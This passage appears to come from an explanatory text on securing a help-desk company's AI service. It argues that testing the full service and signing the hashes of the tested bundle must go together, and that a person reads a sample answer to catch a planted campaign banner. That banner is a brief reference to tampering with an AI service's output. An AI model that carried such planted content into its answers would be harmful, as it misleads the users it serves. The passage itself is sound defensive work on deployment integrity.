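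The two approaches also depend on each other. A test of the complete service applies only to the files tested, so the result is of little use if someone can replace one of them afterwards. The help-desk company could run its tests first, then sign the hashes of the tested bundle together with the results, and configure its servers to start only that bundle. Before signing, someone would still have to read at least one answer to keep the campaign banner out.
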